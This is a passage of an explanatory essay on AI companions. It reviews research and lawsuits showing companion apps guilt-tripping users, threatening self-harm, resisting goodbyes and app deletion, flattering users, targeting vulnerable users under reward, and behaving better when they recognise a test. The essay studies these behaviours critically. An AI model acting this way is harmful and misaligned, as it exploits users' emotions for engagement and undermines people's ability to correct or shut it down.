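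More use doesn't always bring more profit, because the company pays for the computing power behind every reply. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI was valued at more than a billion dollars in March 2023 with no revenue. It went bankrupt in October 2026. A company that charges a flat subscription may lose money on its most talkative customers, but it still needs them to renew, so it has a reason to make leaving difficult.

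### Tactics in romantic relationships

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. Thirteen of them also shared some or all of their chats.

Companions often pushed for more intimacy. One man set up a scene in which he and his ChatGPT character slept in separate rooms, but the character climbed into his bed. Others claimed to need care. When a student told his companion he was tired of studying, it said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. Another user had to swear again and again that she loved her companion.

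Some apps contacted people who weren't using them. While one woman was visiting her boyfriend, her companion sent notifications asking why she was with a person and not with it. Another woman's companion "blocked" her whenever they argued. Winning it back used up her free messages for the day, and she then had to pay for more.

In the worst case, a woman was dating a Character.AI companion that another user had based on a mentally ill character from a book. It insulted her and told her what to wear. When she tried to break up with it, it wrote that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't real, but the threat left her afraid to try another such relationship.

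Chen and Hiniker call these tactics "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface features that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. Such patterns are older than AI companions. On some websites, for example, the button for declining an offer reads "No, I like paying full price".

The definition doesn't require anyone to have intended the manipulation, but it does require judging whose interests a message serves, which can be difficult. Companions in the study ended almost every reply with a question. Good supporters also ask questions before giving advice, so a question alone is weak evidence of manipulation. A question is more suspicious when the user has finished talking. For example, when one man told his companion that he felt better, it asked him to describe the feeling further and offered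 to "sweet-talk" him for a while.

The study can't show how common these tactics are. Chen and Hiniker recruited people through online communities and approached some who had already posted about their relationships, so the sample may overrepresent intense experiences. Most participants chose which parts of their chats to share. Six of the 16 used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, so the findings aren't only about companion apps.

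Most participants also thought the relationship had done them good overall. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), which covers the same 16 people, participants describe gaining confidence and feeling understood. A companion can provide these benefits and still manipulate users, who would have little reason to stay if it gave them nothing.

### What happens when users say goodbye

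The evidence is better for one tactic, discouraging people from ending a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that people said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations on three chatbot systems, and more often in longer conversations. An app can therefore often tell when somebody is about to leave.

The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and said goodbye, 200 times for each app. Only the apps' replies were real, although the paper's abstract calls these exchanges "real farewells". In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative.

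| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Another 13% described physically restraining the user, such as by grabbing their arm.

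To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When it wrote that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Guilt, pressure and restraint also worked, but kept people for only 42 to 63 seconds. The researchers report in the abstract that manipulation increased engagement "by up to 14×", a multiple that is large partly because people sent so few messages after an ordinary goodbye.

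The promise of one more thing made people curious enough to stay, and all the manipulative replies provoked some anger, which led people to write back. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it, including one who told the chatbot to take care of itself.

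In another experiment, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't seem to depend on a close bond. It also carried little risk for the company. When 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, the average out of 100 was 43 for the promise of one more thing, 46 for a neutral reply, 70 for guilt and 74 for restraint.

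The researchers paid these participants to talk once to an unfamiliar chatbot. Staying an extra 80 seconds is far from emotional dependence, and regular users may learn to ignore the trick. But guilt may work better on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year, which the experiments didn't test.

### Whether anyone intends the manipulation

Developers must have built the notifications and the limits on free messages, since a language model can't add these to an app by itself. But they may not have intended lovers' quarrels to use up the free messages. The limits may exist mainly to control computing costs.

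The wording of a manipulative reply could have several sources. A developer may have told the model to keep users talking. Training may have rewarded long conversations or users' approval. In laboratory experiments, rewarding approval taught a model to target vulnerable users. The model may also be imitating jealous lovers in the fiction it was trained on or, on some apps, playing a character that another user wrote. De Freitas and colleagues leave open which of these explains their results. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as an assistant, but its character also made uninvited advances, so at least some of this behaviour probably wasn't part of a plan to sell romance.

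A company can also end up with manipulative replies without intending to, by testing which ones keep users talking. Suppose it tries several responses to a goodbye and keeps the one that produces the longest sessions. If its users behave like the people in the experiments, it will choose the response that promises one more thing, and it will get few complaints to alert it to the problem.

Whatever causes manipulative replies, developers can apparently avoid them. Flourish, a wellness app, gave none in 200 conversations. It belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and sold no premium extras at the time.

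### Bodies and constant presence

In *Embodiment as Sociomaterial Factor in Empathic Agents*, Schmidmaier and Mayer (2026) argue that a physical body could make emotional dependence more likely. A robot stays visible in the home even when nobody is using it, so it may become the first thing a person turns to with a problem. Its owner may also stop noticing its cameras and microphones. The argument is plausible, but the paper offers no measurements to support it.

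The 16 young adults became attached to companions without bodies, so a body isn't necessary for attachment. Realistic images and animation seemed to strengthen the bond for some. One man went back to an app he had tried to leave, partly because its characters waved and moved their mouths as they talked. But a human appearance doesn't always make people more open. In the drinking counsellor study, people felt better able to disclose things to the text version than to either animated character.

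Constant availability may matter more than appearance. Several participants valued a companion that answered at any hour, and one woman went from chatting about two hours a day to chatting from morning until she fell asleep. A phone already makes this possible, but a robot might remove one reason for leaving, since another woman ended her relationship with her companion partly because she wanted to spend time with a partner in person.

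### When a companion changes or disappears

Users can become attached to a companion that a company may change or withdraw at any time. According to De Freitas and colleagues, Replika users reported something like grief when the app removed erotic role-play. Chen and Hiniker cite research in which users experienced a model's sudden withdrawal as a betrayal, or even as the death of someone irreplaceable.

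Smaller failures can also hurt users. One woman in their study found that part of a conversation with her companion had vanished from the app, and later learned that she might never get it back. Another wondered after each update whether her companion was still the same or a different model with his memories.

Seven of the 16 participants had broken up with a companion, and five of the seven later returned. One said that she struggled to adjust to life without hers and that the relationship "feels like taking drugs", though her comparison doesn't establish an addiction.

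This attachment complicates making companions safer. If a developer retrains a model to flatter people less or to refuse sexual role-play, some users will feel they have lost the partner they knew. But leaving the model unchanged could put other users at risk.

### People in crisis

A user in danger may tell no one but an agent. Some of the young adults told their companions about problems that they kept from friends and family because they didn't want to be a burden. A friend who hears about suicidal thoughts can visit or call for help, but a companion app can usually do little more than reply, so the user's safety can depend heavily on whether the app detects the danger and urges the user to contact someone.

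De Freitas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a small percentage of companion users disclosed mental health crises, and the chatbots often responded inadequately or even harmfully. Tactics for keeping users attached could make such failures worse. When one woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion wrote that they might not understand her but he would always stay by her side. This is harmless enough about a concert, but similar words to a suicidal teenager might discourage them from telling their parents.

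Agreement is also dangerous when a user has lost touch with reality. Someone who believes that strangers are following them may feel comforted if an agent agrees, but may also become more certain of the belief. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT drove a man with bipolar disorder deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

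Companions can also encourage false beliefs about themselves. One told a user that its existence was "simply the truth". In Chen and Hiniker's study, a quarter of participants suggested that their companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife. This isn't evidence of mental illness, since many people hope to meet loved ones after death.

Trials that find little average harm can't rule out rare but severe harms. If a product contributed to a suicide attempt by one user in 100,000, a trial of 1,000 people would have about a 1% chance of including such a case. Among 100 million users, there would be about 1,000. Individual cases show what can go wrong, but not how often it happens or whether the person would have come to harm anyway.

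### The cases against Character.AI

Most of the public evidence about deaths comes from lawsuits, which begin with one side's account. Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that his long and intimate conversations with the company's chatbots caused his death.

According to court records reviewed in *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), the defendants argued that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech ruled out all the claims. They also argued that the app wasn't a product under product liability law, and Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app.

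In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also ruled that the app was a product for claims about its defects, such as the alleged lack of age checks, rather than the ideas it expressed. She did not decide whether the app had caused the boy's death.

The parties announced a settlement in principle in January 2026, and Garcia permanently dropped the case in October. Three other families also settled their suits against the company. The court never decided what caused her son's death, and whether a chatbot's output is protected speech remains unresolved.

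Kentucky's attorney general has also sued Character.ai, alleging that its chatbots encouraged users to starve and injure themselves in 2025 (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). The company has since added safety measures, and Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for its app with a bid worth over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Character.AI also says the service will continue under an owner committed to its safety standards. The deal includes 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

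Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that 42 attorneys general tried to stop the sale of users' chats. An offer made before the auction would have put no privacy limits on the buyer. A company that users have never heard of may therefore end up owning the conversations in which they confided in a companion. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 3 and 4 December, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

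### The cases against OpenAI

The suits against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions and has assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent.

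Individuals and families are suing too. In a wrongful death suit against OpenAI, a parent claims that ChatGPT did too little to prevent their child's suicide (Washenko, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. California's courts are handling many of the private cases together.

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed the best-known private case against OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI has denied responsibility, arguing that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the terms of use. When Moen checked the records on 25 October 2026, no court had ruled on the states' claims against OpenAI or found any chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

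## When influencing a user's emotions is wrong

The lawsuits concern users who suffered serious harm. An agent might also wrong a user who feels better after a conversation, for example by comforting her with a falsehood or talking her out of justified anger. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about when an agent wrongs a user in this way.

### Whether displayed empathy deceives

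Suppose the agent tells the job candidate that it is heartbroken for her. The argument that this deceives her has four premises:

1. The reply leads her to believe that the agent feels sorry for her.
2. The agent feels nothing.
3. Her false belief is what comforts her.
4. It is wrong to comfort people by giving them false beliefs.

*Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2015) quotes an early version of this argument, which Sparrow and Sparrow made in 2006 about robots that care for elderly people. They thought any happiness from such robots would mostly come from "delusions that cause people to feel loved or cared for by robots". The 2015 paper replies that a program can't intend to deceive anyone, and that its designers usually want natural communication, not false beliefs. It adds that people happily respond to film characters whose emotions are just as artificial.

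Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that deception doesn't require intention. A moth's colouring deceives birds without the moth intending it. Some people with dementia believe a therapy doll is a real baby and give up their bed for it, though the manufacturer only meant to make a toy. This answers the point about intentions well, since the candidate's belief is equally false whatever the designers meant. But Sharkey and Sharkey don't accept the fourth premise as it stands. They consider such deception wrong when it harms individuals or society, whereas Sparrow held that even a comforting illusion violates a duty to see the world as it is.

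Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, challenges the second premise with an argument about the evidence for feelings, not about what feelings are. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so people judge them by behaviour. Danaher argues that we should judge robots the same way, and that if a robot consistently and completely behaves as if it cares, its user is entitled to treat the care as genuine.

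Current agents do badly by Danaher's own standard of consistency. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) report in *In praise of empathic AI* that ChatGPT expressed sorrow at their worries while stating that it couldn't share feelings as humans do. Language models have also learned from a lot of sympathetic writing by people, so they could produce the right words whether or not they felt anything. Sympathetic behaviour would be better evidence of feeling in an animal, which has no such text to imitate.

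The deception argument is weakest when users know all this and are comforted anyway. Inzlicht and colleagues compare them to viewers who become absorbed in the life of a television character. They can also be compared to patients who take open-label placebos, dummy treatments that doctors identify as such. Hardman and Miller (2025), in *A worthwhile wager*, note that people generally consider these placebos ethical because the patient knows the truth. Tresker and Louhiala (2026) disagree in *Open-Label Placebos Are Deceptive and Should Not Be Used in Clinical Practice*. Thornton (2026), in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, also draws on placebos and suggests that even clear benefits may not justify using AI for empathy.

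A user can know she is talking to a program and still misunderstand it. More than a third of the Americans classed as AI companion users believe that AI cares about their well-being. The third premise may be true of some of them. It is also partly true of people who think a human wrote the reply, since the same words comfort them less when labeled as coming from an AI.

The argument therefore works against agents that pass as human, and Inzlicht and colleagues agree that using empathic AI without disclosure is "dishonest and manipulative". It doesn't work against an agent that helps an informed user by making sense of what happened to her. For users who know the agent is a program but think it cares, careful wording would remove much of the problem. An agent can validate the candidate's disappointment without claiming to be heartbroken. Honesty won't prevent every harm, though, because even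 fully aware users can become deeply attached, as Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feeling Machines*.

### Whether a program should decide which feelings to soothe

In *Computer says "No"*, Curry and Cercas Curry (2022) argue that conversational AI shouldn't try to regulate users' emotions at all. They reason that emotions, including painful ones, inform and motivate people. Grief can show someone how much she valued what she lost. If a boss refuses to promote the best person because of her gender, anger may move a colleague to complain, but the colleague may let it go if a chatbot calms them down.

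An agent therefore needs to determine whether an emotion is appropriate before soothing or encouraging it. Curry and Cercas Curry describe several ways an emotion can be inappropriate. Fear doesn't fit a situation with no danger. Fear of tsunamis fits, because they are dangerous, but it is unreasonable if it rests on the belief that they cause genetic mutations. Anger at a gunman may be justified but unwise to show, and delight in another person's pain may be immoral. How pleasant an emotion is doesn't show whether it is appropriate. The right response also depends on the user's character. A friend might encourage anger in someone who rarely stands up for herself, but play down an arrogant person's pride even when he has earned it.

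Their other premises are that programs don't understand emotions well enough to make such judgements, have no sound values for deciding which feelings to validate, and can't take responsibility for mistakes. A program that soothed every painful feeling would be an "emotional pacifier", and the happiness it produced would be only the absence of bad feelings.

This last worry applies directly to training methods that reward an agent for improving a simulated user's mood. The agent earns the same reward whether it relieves needless shame or talks someone out of guilt they ought to feel. The premise about understanding is less secure. Programs often misread faces, but a user who explains her situation in writing gives a language model much more information. Responsibility can rest with the developer, as it does for other products.

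The conclusion is also too broad. An agent has to answer a message from a distressed user, and even a cold reply influences the user's feelings. Curry and Cercas Curry accept that validating emotions may help in psychotherapy and education, but if a program understands too little to console someone after an interview, it seems unlikely to understand enough to help treat depression. Perhaps the difference is that a therapy program has a clearer goal and professionals who are accountable for it, but then the problem is how companies deploy agents rather than artificial empathy itself.

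People can also soothe the wrong emotions. Curry and Cercas Curry argue in a footnote to an earlier version of their paper that a mistake doesn't become permissible for a machine because humans make it. They are right, but comparing the agent with people still matters for deciding whether a user would be better off without it.

Inzlicht and colleagues base their defence on this comparison. They set aside whether AI can really empathise and ask whether its expressions of empathy help the people who receive them. They argue that AI doesn't tire, while people find empathy exhausting and often avoid it. In their own trials, ChatGPT also expressed empathy equally for different social groups. They also cite evidence that people disclose more to virtual agents because they fear judgement less, and that disclosing to a chatbot can feel as good as disclosing to a person. One of Inzlicht's colleagues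 on the paper is the psychologist Paul Bloom, whose book *Against Empathy* Curry and Cercas Curry cite for the opposing view.

Some of this evidence was weak. The trials of ChatGPT were informal. In a study that found its medical answers more empathetic than doctors', healthcare professionals rated the answers, not the patients who had asked the questions. Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledged that recipients' own views mattered more.

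In a later essay, *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts*, Inzlicht and Cameron add that critics compare AI with an ideal friend, while real friends are sometimes distracted or only going through the motions. This is a fair point about the candidate at two in the morning, who may have nobody else to talk to. One reader replied that most studies measure only how people feel right afterwards, which doesn't show whether the AI is good for them.

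An agent that never tires can still soothe feelings that a person needs, so tirelessness doesn't answer Curry and Cercas Curry's main point. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Desmond Ong gives the example of loneliness, which is unpleasant but motivates people to look for company. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* predicts that constant artificial sympathy will stop people from seeking or giving empathy. Inzlicht and colleagues concede that unconditional empathy could also validate somebody's wish to exploit the people close to them. They leave open whether AI has the moral discernment to avoid this.

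The defence therefore gives a good reason to offer artificial empathy to people who would otherwise get none, but no reason to build agents that treat every painful feeling as a fault to correct.

### Four cases of possible manipulation

An agent can also influence a user's emotions for a purpose she would reject. Most people would call this manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what separates manipulation from ordinary influence.

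Several scholars hold that manipulation is always hidden, which would explain why its victims can't resist it, but Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that it is sometimes open. For example, one tactic listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* is a man making it clear that he will sulk or withdraw his friendship unless a woman does what he wants. This may work even though she can see what he is doing.

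Other accounts focus on exploiting a weakness. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes and then rejects the most influential of these, by the philosopher Robert Noggle. On Noggle's account, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator considers the norms for beliefs, desires or emotions. For example, someone might make a friend feel guilty while knowing that she has done nothing wrong. This account covers open guilt trips, but it is hard to apply to programs, which may have no opinion about when guilt is justified.

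A third approach judges influence by whose interests it serves. Sharkey and Sharkey attribute to Sorell and Draper the view that a robot's deception is wrong only if it manipulates people into serving the deceiver's interests. Danaher similarly asks whose motives a robot's signals really serve, and calls this the "Cyrano de Bergerac question", after the play in which Cyrano writes love letters that another man passes off as his own. But whose interests are served can't be the whole test. A salesman who accurately describes a coat serves the shop without manipulating anyone, and a woman who fakes an illness to stop her husband drinking manipulates him for his own good.

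The accounts give different answers in four cases:

| Case | Is the purpose hidden? | Does it exploit a weakness? | Whose interest does it mainly serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counsellor expresses concern about drinking | No | Only if it frightens or shames the user | The user's |
| A tutor hides disappointment | No, only a reaction | No | The pupil's |
| A shop agent detects loneliness and uses it to sell | Yes | Yes | The shop's |
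| A companion pleads with a user to stay | In part | Yes | The company's |

The counsellor's purpose is open because the user came for help with drinking. If it looks concerned while reporting that he drinks far more than most people, its expression draws his attention to a real reason for cutting down. If it exaggerates the danger to frighten him, it manipulates him. The test of interest does not distinguish these cases, because he would benefit from drinking less in both.

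When a virtual tutor estimates that a pupil has done badly, it may show an encouraging face instead of a sad one, though it has no feeling of disappointment to suppress. Danaher borrows a human parallel from Isaac and Bridewell, in which someone avoids judging a friend's poem by saying that it must have taken a lot of work. If hiding anything counted as manipulation, ordinary tact would too. The tutor does wrong only if the pupil leaves believing that a wrong answer was right.

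The shop agent fails every test if it becomes more affectionate because a customer sounds lonely, then recommends something expensive. The customer doesn't know why the agent is so kind, and the kindness works because he lacks it elsewhere. The case is less clear if the agent instead recommends a cookery class he would enjoy. He might welcome the suggestion, but he still couldn't judge it properly without knowing what prompted it.

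A companion that pleads with a user to stay is a hard case for accounts that say manipulation must be hidden, because the user can see that the character is trying to keep him there. He may overlook the company's financial interest in the plea. Even if he knows about it, the plea can exploit his reluctance to hurt someone. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) raise a safety objection in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. They argue that using emotional tactics to keep users from leaving conflicts with corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to change or shut down an AI system without resistance. They cite reports that Replika chatbots had tried to dissuade users from deleting the app.

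Asking whether influence exploits a weakness gives the most plausible verdicts in these cases, but influence with a hidden purpose can be manipulative even if it exploits no weakness. Neither test settles whether influence that nobody planned is manipulative. Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* offers an account that doesn't require ill will. On this view, influence is manipulative when it isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person. A developer can apply this by asking why a company or a training process selected a reply. If a company kept the agent's promise of "one more thing" because it lengthened conversations, the reply is manipulative on this view, even if the agent did have something to add. The account may be too broad, since a joke that cheers somebody up doesn't aim to reveal reasons either.

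### When a user's goals conflict or change

An agent that avoids manipulation still has to decide which of a user's goals to serve. The candidate planned to practise on Wednesday, but that day she wants to watch television and be told she deserves a rest.

An agent that learned her goals from her behaviour might conclude that she prefers television. Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment Dialogues*, point out that behaviour shows a person's present habits, not the habits they want. They propose that the agent discuss the mismatch with the user. The conversation starts with the immediate problem, such as whether to move a practice session, and continues to the user's broader goals and values if necessary. The agent also updates its user model. In their example, a man dislikes his exercise schedule, and the agent asks whether he has lost motivation. He says he only wants more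 variety, so the agent adds swimming, whereas one that had only noticed the missed sessions might have sent more reminders.

Chen and colleagues showed six such situations to 13 adults in two focus groups. One participant thought the user should be able to tell the app he wasn't exercising that day, so it would stop bothering him. Another complained that an agent that didn't argue was "not supporting him to be healthier". The participants were mostly in their twenties and discussed written dialogues instead of using an agent, so their reactions can suggest designs but can't show which ones work. Chen and colleagues deliberately leave open whether an agent should follow a user's momentary wish or long-term need.

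One partial solution is to ask in advance. On Sunday, the agent could ask the candidate what it should do if she wants to skip Wednesday's practice. On Wednesday, it could remind her of her answer once and then accept her decision. This gives her lasting aim some weight without letting the agent overrule her, which matters because she may be exhausted and need the rest more than the practice.

Asking the user works less well if the agent has changed what she wants. Kirk and colleagues note that standard methods of aligning AI with human goals treat those goals as stable and independent of the AI. But in a long relationship, the agent can influence both the user's goals and how she judges its help. They use the term "socioaffective alignment" for aligning an AI system with human goals while accounting for how the user and the AI influence each other.

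They call the corresponding failure "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean. In the social version, an agent uses social cues to shape a user's preferences or perceptions, gaining longer conversations, more disclosure or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being.

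Suppose the candidate initially values an evening with friends at 7 out of 10 and an evening with the agent at 4. After months of flattery, she values them at 3 and 8. If she now spends the evening with the agent, her satisfaction is 8 instead of 4, so a system that rewards satisfaction will count this as progress. By her original values, she has given up a 7 for a 4. Her old preferences favour her friends and her new ones favour the agent, so neither set is enough to judge whether the change was good for her.

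Friends and teachers also change what people want, often for the better. Kirk and colleagues accept that it is hard to distinguish legitimate change from undue influence. They suggest helping users notice patterns in the relationship that they wouldn't endorse if they were aware of them. This helps only up to a point, because the flattery that produced the candidate's new preferences may also lead her to endorse them.

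Kirk and colleagues also propose using the basic psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of belonging) as a standard that doesn't change with a user's wishes. An agent that wrote all of a job seeker's interview answers would give her what she asked for but leave her no better at interviews. They suggest that an agent could sometimes make help slightly harder to get, so that users keep their skills. The danger is that a company would then decide what its users need, and its interest in selling its product might bias that decision.

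The way a user's goal changed is probably the best evidence of whether the agent should respect the change. If the candidate stops applying after realizing, in conversation with the agent, that she dislikes the job, the agent can help her look for something else. If she stops after the agent has spent weeks telling her that no employer deserved her, it should remind her of her original aim and suggest that she talk to someone else. It has more reason to suggest an outside opinion when the company profits from the change.

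### Consent to inferred feelings

An empathetic agent relies on estimates of feelings that the user may not have chosen to reveal. If the candidate says "I'm fine" in a flat voice, she hasn't told the agent that she is sad, but it may infer this from her tone. Chen and colleagues distinguish information that users provide for a user model from information that a system infers. Users can keep quiet to limit what they provide, but they have little control over what a system infers from their tone of voice.

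A user who lets an agent use the microphone has not agreed to have their mood assessed. Danaher discusses a robot that turns its eyes away from a user while a concealed camera keeps recording, and argues that hiding a capacity this way is a form of betrayal. A voice agent would do something similar if it seemed only to listen while it scored the user's loneliness for advertisers.

People also infer one another's feelings without asking, but a friend who notices that the candidate is sad doesn't usually keep a searchable record of it or sell it. Sharkey and Sharkey worry about children who confide in an internet-connected toy because they think it is their friend, without realising that a company could use what they say to influence what they buy. Adults who accepted the terms of service may not understand this much better.

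An agent's empathy makes a user's consent harder to interpret. Chavan and colleagues report that users are more likely to disclose sensitive information to a system that seems attuned to their emotions. A user whom an agent has just comforted for an hour may agree to share her data because refusing feels ungrateful. A company that wanted a considered answer would ask at another time, in plain language, and give her the same support if she refused.

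Banning emotional inference would be impractical for agents that run on language models, since these models represent emotions as part of processing text. A ban could also be dangerous, because a suicidal user may never say so directly. Consent is more useful if it covers what the agent does with its estimate of the user's emotions. A user might let an agent adapt its next reply to her apparent mood but refuse to let it store the estimate, share it or use it to sell her something. If she lets the agent keep a record, she needs to be able to see and correct it.

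When the candidate says she is fine, the agent could ask once whether she would like to talk, and drop the subject if she says no. This would use its guess about how she feels to give her a choice. Passing the same guess to the company that sells the £200 interview course would require a separate agreement.

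## Safeguards, tests and laws

Asking the candidate whether she wants to talk protects her from a wrong guess about her mood. Developers can add similar safeguards to how the agent infers her goals, replies, remembers the conversation and learns from it. The evidence for these safeguards is uneven, and the law requires only some of them.

### Safeguards at each step

Asking the user can help with goals as well as feelings, as it did on some of Sikes and Sreedharan's puzzles. But the user there was a language model. A real user may not admit to being lonely, and may tire of an agent that checks every guess. The agent could ask only when the answer would change its reply. For example, it needs to know whether the candidate wants sympathy or practice, but not whether she is sad or disappointed if it would sympathise either way.

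An agent with a memory can repeat a wrong guess for months. Suppose the candidate skips one practice session and the agent records that she gives up easily. If she can see this note in the user model, she can correct it. No published trial appears to have tested whether users who can edit an agent's model of them get better support. Correcting the note may also not be enough, because a language model forms new estimates whenever it reads a conversation. If the old messages remain, the agent may reach the same conclusion again, so she needs to be able to delete those too.

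During training, developers can leave users' moods and the length of conversations out of the reward. This removes one incentive to flatter people, but *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* reports that a model still learned to take users' side after the mood score was replaced. A company can also bring back the incentive for long sessions after training if it keeps whichever version of an agent people use longest. Mood and session length are more useful as warnings than as rewards. A user whose sessions get longer while her mood between them gets worse may be becoming dependent, but a developer who rewarded long sessions would count her as a success.

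The safeguard with the clearest evidence is having the agent accept a user's goodbye. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people left much sooner when the agent replied with an ordinary goodbye than when it replied with a manipulative one. Nobody seems to have tested whether ordinary goodbyes make regular users less dependent over several months.

Limiting an agent's memory protects privacy, because the agent can't reveal what it hasn't stored. It is less likely to prevent attachment, since people in the study by Akbulut and colleagues grew closer to a model that remembered nothing about them. It can also make support worse, as happened in the LifeSide benchmark with systems that retrieved only a few past records. A developer could instead set when each memory expires, so that the agent remembers a user's job interview until the user has said how it went.

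If a user is in danger, the agent should involve another person. The companion agent Auri uses keyword screening and several language models to detect extreme emotions, danger and over-dependence in messages. When it detects one of these, it adds instructions to the model's prompt to prioritize reassurance and referrals to professionals in the next reply. Qin and colleagues studied how coherent and emotionally supportive Auri seemed, so their study is not evidence that this screening prevents harm.

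After a referral, the user still has to seek help. An app could alert a relative itself, but when danger is rare, most alarms are false. Suppose 100 of 100,000 users are in immediate danger, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It flags 90 people who are in immediate danger and 999 who aren't, so only about 8% of its alarms are real (90 / 1,089). Contacting a relative after every alarm would needlessly expose the private troubles of those 999 people. The app could first ask the user directly about suicide, then have a trained person read the conversation. Researchers supervised the conversations in the Therabot trial and could step in, so its good results don't show how safe the agent would be without supervision.

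### Tests before release

In most tests for manipulation and emotional reliance, one language model plays the user, the model being tested replies, and a third model checks the replies for unwanted behaviour. The test in which GPT-4o played a user saying goodbye to six companion apps is a simple example that any developer could run before a release.

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. The test checks for replies that encourage an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated grader found that an updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. But the right standard is uncertain. Clinicians who judged replies to mental health conversations for OpenAI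 agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

A test that counts familiar manipulative tactics may miss an agent that steers people by other means. The agents that Sabour and colleagues tested could steer people without a list of such tactics. Experiments with real people, such as those in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, can measure what users believe and do afterwards, but they cost much more.

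Passing a small test is weak evidence about rare behaviour. If a model has no failures in n independent conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Flourish gave no manipulative replies in 200 goodbyes, so its true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, or 15,000 manipulative replies per million goodbyes.

Tests can also leave out the users who matter most, such as the vulnerable 2% whom a model learned to target in experiments by Williams and colleagues. If a developer tests 50 randomly chosen personas from such a population, the chance that none belongs to the 2% is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The developer would need about 150 personas for a 95% chance of including at least one. Developers who know which people are vulnerable can deliberately include more of them, but a model may find a weakness that nobody thought to test.

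Tests with simulated users can't measure whether an agent leads people to lose sleep or neglect their friends. A conversation of ten or twenty turns also can't show whether someone will miss the agent a month later. The AI Security Institute's randomised trials measured this. A developer who releases a new model every few months could run such a trial only by delaying the release or continuing to study users afterwards. Some models can also recognise that a conversation is a test, and may behave better in it than they would with a customer.

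### The European Union

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans a manipulative system if it meets four conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. It materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

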